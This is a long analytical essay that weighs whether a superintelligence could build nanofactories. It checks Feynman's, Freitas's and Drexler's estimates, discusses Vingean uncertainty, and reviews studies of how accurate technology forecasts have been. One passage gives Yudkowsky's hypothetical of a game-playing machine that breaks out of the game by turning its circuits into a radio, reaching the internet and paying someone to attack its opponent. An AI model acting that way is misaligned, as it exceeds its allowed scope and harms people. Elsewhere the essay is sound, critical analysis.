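Feynman estimated that all the world's books would fit in a speck of dust. He allowed 100 atoms for each of about 10¹⁵ bits, which comes to 10¹⁷ atoms, or a cube 0.127 millimetres wide. The New Atlantis' *The Nanotechnology Revolution* notes that he had no clear idea how to make such tiny machines. He offered a $1,000 prize for reducing a printed page to 1/25,000 scale, at which the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit on a pinhead, and he paid it in 1985.

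Yudkowsky and Soares compare Feynman's estimate with a modern two-terabyte memory card. The card holds 17.6 trillion bits, 57 times fewer than all those books, and they say its storage element measures 0.6 millimetres per side. They conclude that engineers have come within three orders of magnitude of Feynman's figure. But a cube 0.6 millimetres wide has about 105 times the volume of Feynman's, so the card stores information about 6,000 times less densely than he proposed, which is closer to four orders of magnitude.

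The real gap is probably even larger. The best flash memory chips store roughly 30 billion bits per square millimetre in a stack of layers about 10 microns thick, which is less than 1/100,000 of Feynman's density.

None of this counts against Feynman's lower bound, because DNA is denser still. But DNA shows only that about 50 atoms can hold a bit and that slow chemical machinery can read it. People who store files in DNA typically need hours to retrieve them. Nobody has shown that a memory can have DNA's density and a flash chip's speed, and Feynman's count of atoms does not show whether such a memory is possible.

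### An artificial red blood cell

The supplement's most detailed example of the method is Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a sphere one micron across that carries oxygen as compressed gas. By Yudkowsky and Soares's account, Freitas calculated that a tank this size, made from a single crystal of diamond or corundum (the mineral of sapphires), could withstand 100,000 atmospheres by a conservative estimate. His design fills it to only 1,000, leaving a hundredfold safety margin. The device would deliver 236 times more oxygen to the tissues than the same volume of natural red cells, and a patient with these artificial cells could go without breathing for about four hours.

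The claim about strength is easy to check. The stress in the wall of a thin spherical tank is

pr/2t

where p is the pressure, r the radius and t the thickness of the wall. At 100,000 atmospheres, a wall 50 nanometres thick would bear about 50 gigapascals, around half the strength of a flawless carbon lattice. At the working pressure it would bear only 0.5, a sixth of what good steel wire can take. So the tank does not need perfect diamond. The wall would take up about 27 per cent of the sphere, however.

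An ideal gas at pressure p and temperature T has p/kT molecules per unit of volume, which for oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres and body temperature is about 24 billion per cubic micron. A red cell has a volume of about 90 cubic microns and contains 280 million haemoglobin molecules, each holding four oxygen molecules, so it carries about 12 million oxygen molecules per cubic micron. The ideal gas therefore holds about 1,900 times as much oxygen in the same volume. Real oxygen at this pressure is only a little over half as dense as the formula predicts, because its molecules take up room, so the advantage falls to a factor of somewhat more than 1,000.

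Freitas's figure of 236 is less than a quarter of this and doesn't look inflated. Much of the difference could arise because only part of the sphere can hold oxygen. The rest holds a similar amount of carbon dioxide, along with pumps, sensors, a computer and a power supply. If walls and machinery took up half the sphere and the two gases shared the rest equally, the device would hold about 270 times as much oxygen as a red cell of the same volume. A pump could also empty the oxygen tank almost completely, while a red cell in a resting person releases only about a quarter of its oxygen.

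The pumps would not need an unreasonable amount of energy either. Compressing oxygen from about 0.13 atmospheres, its pressure in the lungs, to 1,000 atmospheres takes at least kT ln(1,000/0.13), or 9 kT per molecule. The body gets about 186 kT from each oxygen molecule it uses to burn glucose, so filling the tank takes at least 5 per cent of the energy the oxygen will provide.

These checks cover a tank of gas. The complete design also assumes that:

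- somebody can manufacture the devices in enormous numbers;
- sorting wheels like those in Drexler's factory can pick oxygen and carbon dioxide out of blood and pump them against high pressure;
- a power supply can run on the glucose in the blood;
- sensors and a computer made of sliding rods can decide when to load and unload;
- the devices stay suspended in the blood;
- the body tolerates them.

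A person at rest uses about 60 litres of oxygen in four hours. If each device delivers 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as a full red cell holds, supplying those 60 litres would take about 10¹⁵ devices, with a combined volume of about half a litre.

The evidence for the last assumption is much weaker than the evidence about the tank. Freitas argued that the body would accept a diamond surface, and some medical implants do have diamond-like coatings. But implants stay in one place, while these devices would circulate in the blood. The liver and spleen normally remove most foreign particles of about this size within hours, and the tank's hundredfold pressure margin would not prevent that.

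Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Freitas's exact design might well fail, since a new design this complex almost always has problems somewhere. But they argue that engineers need to find only one design that works. If a working design achieved only a tenth of the advantage Freitas calculated, it would still carry more than 20 times as much oxygen as blood cells do. He has established fairly firmly that a given volume can hold far more oxygen than it does in a red cell. It is still an open question whether such a device could work inside a person.

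### When cautious assumptions conflict

Safety margins produce a bound only if they all push the answer in the same direction. Freitas's later estimate of how quickly replicators could consume the biosphere did not meet this condition. Rintamaki describes Freitas's paper as an argument against a surprise takeover by replicators. That argument required an upper limit on how fast replicators could spread, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that Freitas interpreted his result as one.

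Freitas took one important assumption from Drexler's *Nanosystems*, that a single hit from radiation would disable a machine. This was a cautious choice for Drexler, who wanted to show that his machines would work even under harsh conditions. In Freitas's calculation, it meant that most of a replicator's mass had to be shielding, and heavier machines take longer to copy. The assumption, which Yudkowsky and Soares say is false, therefore made the danger look smaller.

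Assumptions that each look cautious can combine into an estimate that is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Suppose the time a machine needs to copy itself is its mass divided by the rate at which it builds, and each of these could be anything from 1 to 10 units. The time could then be anywhere from 0.1 (1/10) to 10 (10/1). Someone who assumes the heaviest machine, to be cautious about engineering, and the fastest building rate, to be cautious about danger, gets 1 (10/10). The true time could be ten times shorter or ten times longer.

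A cautious design can also make a machine look much harder to build than it is. *Nanosystems* gives a rough design for a robotic arm of 4 million atoms that can move and turn its tip in every direction. Drexler treated the arm as continuous material instead of specifying each atom, an approach that is safer for large parts than for small ones. Yudkowsky and Soares report that when designers later sketched a similar machine atom by atom, they needed only 2,596 atoms, about 1,500 times fewer.

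The two arms may not be equally capable, though. A machine of the same shape with 1,500 times fewer atoms is about 11.5 times smaller in every direction, so it can reach only a small part of the space. It is also about 11.5 times less stiff, so its tip wobbles about 3.4 times as far. Nobody has built either arm. Even so, the comparison suggests that the part counts in *Nanosystems* may not be the minimum. The 4-million-atom design gives a lower bound on the performance that is possible, so its atom count doesn't show that the first arm built must be extremely hard to make.

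### From possible to soon

The economist Robin Hanson admires *Nanosystems* and thinks little in it is likely to be very wrong. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he agrees that physics allows factories with vastly greater abilities than today's. He expects them to be not much bigger than their products, to waste less, and to cost little more to run than their energy, cooling and raw materials. He objects to Drexler's later claims that all this could arrive suddenly and perhaps soon. According to Hanson, Drexler argues carefully that the technology is possible, but his only argument for suddenness is that a finished nanofactory could do many things quickly. Industry eventually produced jets that can fly round the world in a day or two, but that did not mean the first country with any industry could take over the world.

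Hanson pictures a wide landscape of intermediate technologies that engineers have to cross. He guessed that they had covered 10 to 30 per cent of it in the 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, without speeding up, and concluded that one to three centuries remained. At a steady pace, his percentages imply 63 to 243 more years, but nobody knows how to measure this kind of progress. The carbon pairs that CBN has since placed could be a large or tiny part of the distance, depending on how hard the later stages are.

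A commenter on Overcoming Bias accepted an estimate of about that size for research by human minds, but thought it reasonable to expect faster progress if machine intelligence did much of the work. Yudkowsky and Soares start from that assumption. If AI made the whole process ten times faster, as Amodei expects for biology, Hanson's range would shrink to between 6 and 24 years. Hanson's criticism of Drexler would still be right, because the faster date would come from a claim about AI research and not from anything in *Nanosystems*.

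The comparison with jets is also weaker for the last stage, because a jet cannot build another jet. A nanofactory that copied itself in hours could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. Hanson's argument works better for the years before that. Useful intermediate machines would spread among competitors, so whoever built the first nanofactory would probably face rivals who already had more than ordinary factories.

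But those intermediate machines may not pay for themselves. Szabo credits a colleague, Tim May, with the idea of a "product desert" between present technology and nanotechnology, where engineers would have little to sell. He suggested writing business plans for imaginary future companies to see which routes across it could make money. Unlike a company, a superintelligence with its own resources might not need each stage to make a profit.

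The record since 1986 gives the doubters some support. *Nanotechnology* (1995), a web page that the statistician Cosma Shalizi revised in July 2026, says that molecular technology has kept improving but not along Drexler's lines, and he doesn't think stupidity or conservatism explains this. Even researchers whom Drexler inspired have moved towards wetter and messier chemistry. Shalizi still calls *Engines of Creation* a model of serious speculation. Four decades of slow progress are good evidence that human researchers have no easy route to Drexler's machines, but weak evidence that the machines are impossible, particularly as very few laboratories have tried to build them.

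### Effects left out of the analysis

A calculation can include only the effects that its designer thought of. This is a serious problem for a machine nobody has built, because people usually discover the other effects by building it. In the 1950s, for example, physicists working on nuclear fusion used well-established laws of electricity and magnetism to calculate how slowly a hot gas of charged particles would leak out of a magnetic field. The laws were right, but the gas leaked far faster in their machines because it developed instabilities and turbulence that the simple calculations had left out. After decades of experiments, later machines hold the gas much better.

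Phoenix replies bluntly to general doubts like these. He says a scientist who thinks molecular manufacturing can't work should either find a specific error in the calculations or say "I don't know" and let engineers try. He is right that a vague suspicion doesn't show a design to be impossible. Smalley at least made specific objections, which others could test.

But the lack of a known fatal flaw is strong evidence for a design only if people have looked hard for one. Suppose a design has an even chance of containing a fatal flaw. If reviewers would catch the flaw nine times out of ten, finding none lowers the chance to 9 per cent. If they would catch it only one time in five, the chance is still 44 per cent. Rintamaki says that surprisingly little technical work on the feasibility of Drexler's machines has appeared in recent years, that most of it is poor, and that only a handful of relevant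 experiments had been published by 2024. The carbon experiments at CBN have added to these, but they test single reactions, and nobody has yet tested a bearing, a sorting wheel or a factory built from such parts.

Drexler's defenders reply, more convincingly, that he needs only one design to work. A designer who runs into an unexpected effect can often change the material, slow the machine down or make it bigger. If ten independent designs each had a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 89 per cent. Fusion researchers and early aircraft builders made progress this way after their first ideas failed.

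Alternative designs help only if they would fail for different reasons. All versions of a diamondoid factory need tools that place carbon reliably, surfaces that slide without wearing out, and some way to keep contaminants away. If one of those were impossible, every version would fail. A machine with many essential parts also has many chances to fail. If its design depends on 100 independent calculations, each 99 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 37 per cent.

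Drexler's calculations deserve more trust for single parts than for whole systems. A few well-tested formulas describe a pressure tank or a stiff rod, and a hundredfold safety margin can absorb most errors in them. A complete factory depends on thousands of interactions, and a small error in an estimated energy can change some results, such as the rate of misplaced atoms, by a factor of ten thousand.

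## Predicting what a smarter mind can do without knowing how

Another common argument, unlike Drexler's, offers no design for critics to check. It holds that a superintelligence would be so much more capable than we are that it would find a way to build a nanofactory, even though nobody today can say how. People often make sound predictions of this kind. A chess beginner, for example, can be sure of losing to a champion without knowing how it will happen. But invention differs from chess in ways that make the prediction about superintelligence less safe, and it is easy to state that prediction so loosely that no evidence could count against it.

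### The story nobody could write

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, ran into this problem when he tried to write fiction about minds greater than human ones. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on an AI alignment reference site that Yudkowsky helped to write, quotes the start of the rejection letter from his editor, John Campbell: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author has to think of everything a character thinks of. He can imitate a faster mind by spending a week on an answer that the character gives in a second, but he can't supply an idea that is beyond him.

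*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) similarly distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would also think better. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He still predicted when superhuman intelligence would arrive, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

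Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the idea with Vinge on an email list. Vinge retreated to a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Robin Hanson complained that this amounted to saying that big changes would come. Hal Finney questioned the popular comparison between humans trying to understand a superintelligence and insects trying to understand humans. He argued that insects predict people quite well at the level of detail that matters to them. A butterfly avoids large animals, which protects it from people with nets. Cockroaches and lice thrive around humans without understanding anything about them.

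Finney's point holds for dangers that resemble old ones. Flies can dodge a swatting hand, but they had no defence against DDT when people began spraying it in the 1940s, because nothing in their past resembled an insecticide.

### Knowing the winner but not the moves

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone who could always predict the next move of the chess engine Stockfish could play as well as Stockfish by making that move. A weaker player therefore can't always predict its moves, but can easily predict who will win. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer grows less sure of its actions and more sure of their result.

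The rating system that chess players use, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, puts a number on the second half of this. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If A's rating is 800 points higher, E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The formula uses nothing about the position on the board or how either player thinks. It needs only ratings, which come from the results of past games.

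Predicting the stronger player's moves is much harder than predicting the result. If the weaker player can guess each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time, the chance of guessing them all in a 40-move game is about one in a trillion. The result is easier to predict because a huge number of different games end with the stronger player winning.

A forecast of a game's result need not follow from forecasts of the individual moves. Arbital shows this with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. On every turn, a human opponent writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make. An imaginary player called RandomBlue then picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. The human assigns the same probabilities to either player's next move, but should expect a much easier game against RandomBlue.

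To see why, suppose that on each turn the human gives a total probability of 3 per cent to moves that are terrible blunders, because he can't tell that they are. RandomBlue will make at least one of these blunders in 70 per cent of 40-move games. Deep Blue will detect them and play other moves.

An unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a bad one, while an unexpected move by Deep Blue suggests that the human missed something. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that it calculated a human would choose about one time in 10,000. Some commentators first took it for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

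In an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that Kasparov plays better than some other grandmaster. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so he would predict the same move from either. Believing Kasparov was better meant giving him a higher probability of winning, and a loss would count against that belief. He compared this to being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but confidently expects to arrive, because the driver wants to get there and knows the roads.

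One commenter saw nothing strange in this. A thermostat set to 20 °C makes a room's temperature predictable, although nobody can say when the heating will switch on. The commenter added that people know what Kasparov can do from his record of beating strong players. A forecaster has no such record for a superintelligence.

### Plans that a forecaster would not recognise

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. An agent may be uncontainable only in some domains. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but the novice can be sure it won't knock the board over. An uncontainable agent also doesn't have to be smarter than people. A program that is less competent than its makers overall can still surprise them by searching among options that people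 rarely consider, so surprising behaviour alone doesn't show superior intelligence.

The stronger form of the idea involves facts that the forecaster doesn't know. Yudkowsky imagines people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but if they saw a drawing of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to think it would work. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the heat escape outdoors. The gas then expands and becomes cold enough to absorb heat from the room. People in the 11th century didn't know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a pump, so a list of every cooling method they knew would have left out the best one.

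Yudkowsky's companion entries extend this from single examples to the world in general. *rich domain* calls a domain rich if it has too many irregular possibilities for people to find all the best strategies, and if its known workings don't easily rule out a given result. *real is rich* proposes that almost all real problems are like this. Even a chess player in a real room can bribe or drug the opponent, or move the pieces while he isn't looking.

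The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats the unpredictability of AI as an impossibility result, and relates it to theorems about computer programs. One of them is Rice's theorem, under which no single method can decide for every possible program whether it will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. The theorem is compatible with Vingean predictions, because people can prove things about individual programs, and Stockfish's opponents can predict that they will lose.

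### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

Noughts and crosses has only 255,168 possible games, and a person who knows the basic strategy can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. In chess, the starting position matters. A player with only a king can't checkmate anyone, so even a perfect engine can do no better than draw from there.

Yudkowsky points out that a machine playing noughts and crosses might get around this by acting outside the game, for example by turning its circuits into a radio, reaching the internet and paying a bystander to punch its opponent. This works because the rules of the game don't limit what happens outside it. But an engineer can't act outside the laws of physics. If no arrangement of atoms does what a nanofactory is supposed to do, no engineer can build one.

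Strong chess players also win partly because their opponents make mistakes. Most experts think perfect play on both sides would lead to a draw, though nobody has proved it. An inventor has no opponent whose mistakes they can exploit. If a molecule sticks to its tool, the inventor succeeds only if some other tool would release it.

The example of the drive to the airport has the same gap. The passenger's confidence depends on there being an airport and an open road to it. A superintelligence is like a very good driver, but its skill doesn't show that a technology is possible or that it can be reached from present tools. Greater intelligence makes it more likely that a way to build the technology will be found if there is one, but it can't get around the laws of physics, and it may still have to wait for experiments and equipment.

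People in the 11th century could have trusted later generations too little or too much. Later generations did find a much better way to cool a house, but they never achieved perpetual motion, which inventors were already dreaming of by the 12th century. The air conditioner is a memorable example partly because we already know that it was invented.

Turning lead into gold falls in between. *strong uncontainability* gives it as a case where known science does limit a smarter agent, since ordinary chemical reagents can't change one element into another. But in 2025, scientists at CERN reported that lead nuclei passing close to one another at nearly the speed of light had produced about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold over several years. The alchemists' goal was physically possible, but by a method they couldn't have imagined and that is useless for making gold in quantity. Nanofactories could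 likewise work but be too expensive to matter.

*Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty* objects to the comparison on different grounds, arguing that AI has done well in domains with clear goals and plenty of data, while scientific discovery often has neither. The point about goals is too strong for molecular engineering, where many steps have a clear test, such as whether a carbon pair stayed where the tool put it. But the shortage of data is a real problem. Ratings exist because players have played many games under the same rules, and nobody has a similar set of results for inventing new kinds of machine.

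Luck can also reduce the advantage of skill. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that beyond some point, extra intelligence helps less in an unpredictable environment, because the number of possibilities to consider grows so quickly. Chess doesn't show this effect, since nothing in it happens by chance.

A forecast of what an agent will do also requires some idea of what it wants. Stockfish's programmers built it to win, but a superintelligence that could build a nanofactory might have no use for one, or might get the same results with fewer resources. Arbital partly answers this by pointing out that people can recognise efficient machinery without knowing its ultimate purpose. If they found superconducting cables in an alien machine, they could guess that the cables carried power, whatever the power was for. Energy and materials are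 useful for so many purposes that better ways of obtaining them are a safer prediction than any particular device.

### Easy and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares try to separate what they can predict from what they can't. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two examples from their book's introduction. Nobody can predict the winning lottery numbers, but it is easy to predict that someone who buys one ticket won't win. Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the ice will melt.

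These two predictions are safe because nearly all possible outcomes would make them true. In the British Lotto draw, a single ticket covers one of about 45 million combinations. Predicting that a strong chess player will win is different, because random moves rarely produce a well-played win and the player has to steer the game towards one. *If Anyone Builds It* counts it as an easier prediction that technology will run close to physical limits. That prediction is more like the chess one. Hardly any of the possible arrangements of atoms perform near a physical limit, so something has to find those few and be able to make them.

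Timing is hard to predict. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but couldn't have predicted that the first test was six years away. They apply the same caution to AI, and note that in two years, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their estimate for general AI from 2049 to 2033.

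Szilard's story also shows how experimental findings can make a possibility easy to predict. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but it required an element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs. He spent years looking among the wrong elements, and by December 1938 he was ready to give up his patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium splits, and by the following spring, experiments had shown that it releases extra neutrons. Before then, he could reason correctly about what would follow if such an element existed, but he hadn't learned from reasoning alone that one did.

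How good is the call about physical limits? The air conditioner is a useful test, because thermodynamics sets a limit on it. Moving heat from a room at temperature T_room to warmer air outside takes work of at least

W = Q (T_outside − T_room) / T_room

where Q is the heat removed and the temperatures are in kelvin. For a room at 25 °C and outside air at 35 °C, one unit of work could in principle remove about 30 units of heat. A good household machine removes about four. Engineers have known the limit since the 19th century and have been building air conditioners for more than a hundred years, but they remain well short of it. Coming much closer would take far larger heat exchangers, which cost more than the electricity they would save.

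A superintelligence might also stop improving a machine once further gains weren't worth the effort. To make the forecast testable, its supporters would have to specify how close to the limit technology will get, for which function, and by when. Energy per computing step would be a good choice, because an AI that runs on many chips would benefit from almost any saving. It would count against the forecast if AI systems far better than human chip designers worked on the problem for decades and came nowhere near the limits for any practical kind of computer, and in its favour if they closed most of the gap.

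But even a correct prediction that a superintelligence would push technology close to its physical limits wouldn't show that nanofactories are possible, because it doesn't identify which designs can work. If no factory made of stiff molecular parts could work, the best attainable technology might be an improved form of biology, and a superintelligence might still bring that close to its limits.

### The floor argument

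Epoch AI proposes estimating what a billion expert-level AIs could build, which avoids having to guess a superintelligence's methods. The same number of smarter AIs could do at least as much.

A chess beginner who can't predict a grandmaster's moves may still find a forced checkmate in three moves. The beginner then knows that the grandmaster could win from the same position, perhaps in fewer moves. If the beginner finds no checkmate, there may still be one. Similarly, a plan that experts could carry out proves that smarter minds could achieve the same result, but failing to find such a plan is much weaker evidence that they couldn't.

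The floor argument holds only if the smarter AIs have at least the same materials, laboratories and time as the experts in the estimate, and are at least as good at every skill the plan requires. Epoch AI accepts that a superintelligence might have uneven abilities. The argument would not cover a system that far surpassed chemists at theory but was worse at diagnosing a faulty microscope, if the plan depended on the microscope. It also shows only what the AIs could do, and they might choose to do something else.

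Economists already reason this way when they estimate how much AI that merely matches human workers would speed up growth. Some conclude that world output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. For nanotechnology, the first step of the argument is the difficult one, because nobody has shown that a billion experts could develop the technology in a few years. They would far outnumber all the researchers the field has ever had, but at first they would have to share a handful of suitable microscopes.

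This argument is easier to test than a general appeal to superior intelligence, because experts can publish their plan and others can try its early stages. If skilled teams with good equipment kept failing at a stage described as routine in the plan, the plan's estimate would lose support. If smarter AIs with the same resources failed at something experts had already done, that would cast doubt on the inference from what experts can do to what smarter minds can do, or show that the AIs weren't better at everything that mattered.

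### Can an appeal to unknown methods be wrong?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes predictions about future superintelligences but none that anyone can test on earlier systems. They are criticising a theory about AI motives, but a similar complaint applies to claims about unknown technology. If a chemist shows that one tool can't release its atom, a proponent can say that a superintelligence would use another. If every known tool fails, the proponent can appeal to undiscovered chemistry. Laboratory results can't support a claim defended this way, because none could count against it.

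The reply is that anyone who says an obstacle will stop a superintelligence, because no known method gets past it, is also making a forecast, namely that nobody will find another method. People in the 11th century would have been wrong to predict this about cooling. *Strong uncontainability* asks why we should think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

That question matters less for nanofactories than for faster-than-light travel, because a nanofactory is supposed to work within the laws that govern atoms at ordinary energies, and those laws have passed a century of tests. But chemists don't know everything these laws allow. They still discover new reactions, so an unknown method could consist of a new arrangement of familiar atoms. Appealing to such a method assumes much less than appealing to new physics, and a critic can't dismiss it just by pointing out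 that the physics is well established.

A single working example would refute the pessimist's claim that no method exists, but no number of failed attempts could fully confirm it unless a general law forbids such a method. An optimist who sets no deadline can therefore always ask for more time.

Both sides can still make predictions that would test their views. An optimist could predict that AI systems better than any of CBN's chemists, working with the company's equipment, would cut the failure rate for placing carbon pairs a thousandfold within two years. If several such forecasts failed, the optimist should become less confident that a lack of intelligence was holding the field back. A pessimist could ask experts to list every method they think might solve a set of open problems, then have the AI systems attempt the problems. If the systems often succeeded with methods that weren't on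 the lists, the pessimist should put less trust in lists of known methods for building a nanofactory.

Such tests could begin before anyone builds a superintelligence, but an optimist could dismiss every failure by saying the systems weren't smart enough yet. To prevent this, the optimist would have to say beforehand how capable a system must be for its failure to count as evidence.

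## How much probability the claim deserves

People who agree about the chemistry of a nanofactory can disagree widely about how likely a superintelligence would be to build one. Nobody can test these estimates directly, because no superintelligence exists. But researchers have checked how many old forecasts of other technologies came true.

### How often technology forecasts come true

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked predictions gathered for the US Department of Defense. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), written for Open Philanthropy, checked forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Its 16 sources included a 1964 survey of experts by the research organisation RAND and *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts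 Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reported how a panel judged 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener had thought very likely by 2000. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked predictions about 2020 that five authors, one of them a novelist, made in the 1990s.

| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as right | Share right |
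|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | about 300 | the event came close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead; 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435, including 128 on technology | the event came close to the predicted date | 35% overall; 37% for technology |
| Albright | 100 | the panel judged the forecast good and timely | under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | the technology existed by 2020 | 76%, with some part marks |

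For Fye and Mullins, "close" meant within 30 per cent of the forecast's length. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years in either direction, and a 30-year forecast by nine. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a 2012 extension of the defence project verified 1,055 forecasts and again found that accuracy fell as forecasts extended further into the future. Mullins found no such decline. In her sample, 34 per cent of ten-year forecasts were right, as were 36 per cent of those made more than 20 years ahead.

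Different scoring rules probably explain much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology arrived by 2020 in any country, even if it was only in experimental use. If a 1996 forecast predicted a machine for 2020 and engineers built it in 2002, they would count the forecast as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the machine came far too early. Kott and Perconti also left out vague forecasts and didn't count technologies that forecasters had failed to foresee.

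Accuracy also varied widely by source. In one NASA document in Mullins's sample, 68 per cent of the forecasts were right, compared with less than 20 per cent in RAND's survey of experts.

Accuracy also depended on the subject. The forecasts that Kott and Perconti assessed averaged 87 per cent on sensing, communications and computing, but 65 per cent on vehicles, weapons and other physical technology. Albright found a similar split: about 80 per cent of forecasts were right for computers and communications, and less than half for everything else. He suggested that the cost and performance of computing were already following steady trends in 1967, which forecasters could extend. A nanofactory is a physical machine with no such trend to extend, so its forecasters should expect to do worse than these averages.

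In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) doubts that anyone can learn much from such records. He had commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy and found its results hard to interpret. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. The 1964 survey, for instance, predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without defining the term. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50 per cent chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90 per cent.

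It is also hard to tell whether the predictions were difficult. Mullins calculated that random guessing would succeed 21 per cent of the time, but she assumed that each event would happen within 59 years and that only the date was unknown. Muehlhauser didn't find this baseline convincing.

Reviews of individual futurists disagree as well. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, paid for a review of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In a 2022 essay, he concluded that their record was fine overall, although Heinlein had done badly. Epoch AI likewise says the record of futurists "really doesn't look so bad". But later in 2022, the programmer Dan Luu graded well-known futurists such as Ray Kurzweil and Michio Kaku and found that most were right about one time in ten or less. He also thought the grading behind Karnofsky's essay was too generous.

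Luu thinks the forecasters who did well knew their subject in depth and learned from their mistakes, while those who applied one big idea to everything did badly. Drexler's work on molecular machines has this depth. The claim that a superintelligence would work it out is closer to a big idea, since someone could say it about any technology.

### Wrong about the date, or wrong about the event

A forecast can fail because the event comes at the wrong time or because it never comes, and Mullins's figures let us separate the two. She set aside 12 forecasts with dates more than 23 years out, which left 423. Of these, 152 came true on time, 84 came true too early or too late, and 187 had not come true when she checked. Forecasts that had not come true were therefore more than twice as common as those that came true at the wrong time. But some of the 187 may still come true, and many concerned things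 like incomes and populations, so the count doesn't measure how often forecasters predict impossible machines.

Mullins also found that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but she could measure a date error only when the event had happened. This can be misleading. Of the 58 events in the forecasts she took from experts, nearly all from RAND's survey, only 19 had happened. Those 19 came about six years sooner than the experts expected, which makes the experts look too cautious if the other 39 are ignored.

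Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, but methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when. Forecasters have no useful data series for nanofactories, so any date has to come from expert judgment, the weaker method for dates.

A missed date can also be evidence that a machine is impossible, but only for people who expected it by then. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a machine is possible and, if it is, a 60 per cent chance that somebody will build it by 2015. When 2015 passes without the machine, the 50 per cent should fall to 29. If they had put the chance of somebody building a possible machine by 2015 at only 5 per cent, the 50 should fall to 49.

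### The dates the field set itself

Supporters of molecular nanotechnology have predicted its arrival too early. In a 1999 passage quoted in titotal's 2023 essay, Yudkowsky reported that Drexler's ballpark figure in 1995 was 2015. He suspected that progress had sped up since then, and his own guess was "no later than 2010". Both dates passed without a nanofactory, and before anyone had reported placing even one pair of carbon atoms with a molecular tool.

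The Nanofactory Collaboration expected to finish the first three of its four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. The 2030 date is still a few years away, but no published experiment has completed even the first stage, which was to build on diamond.

A lack of money explains part of this. titotal doesn't blame the Collaboration for missing its targets, and notes that it had less funding than it wanted. GiveWell reported that the Foresight Institute took in about $814,000 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing took in $2,194. The US government was spending over $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology but had no focused programme for atomically precise manufacturing. Richard Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. He still thought progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard, while Drexler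 blamed the lack of agreement about whether the goal was feasible and how to reach it.

Funding also makes some forecasts impossible to score. In 2015 Drexler and Phoenix suggested a timeline of a decade, on condition of investment. The decade has passed and the investment never came, so they were neither right nor wrong. Anyone who forecasts without such a condition, as Yudkowsky did in 1999, has to predict the funding too.

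titotal's own forecast was much more cautious. He compared the field with fusion power, which people have long mocked for always being 20 years away, and said that molecular nanotechnology looked about 20 years away from reaching that stage. At the current rate of research, he guessed, it would take at least 60 years, if it happened at all. One of his reasons was that researchers had not managed to place even one carbon pair. CBN's 2026 preprints have since reported well over a hundred successful placements, so that reason no longer holds. His other reasons do, including the need to build complex three-dimensional structures and to supply the machine with carbon and energy.

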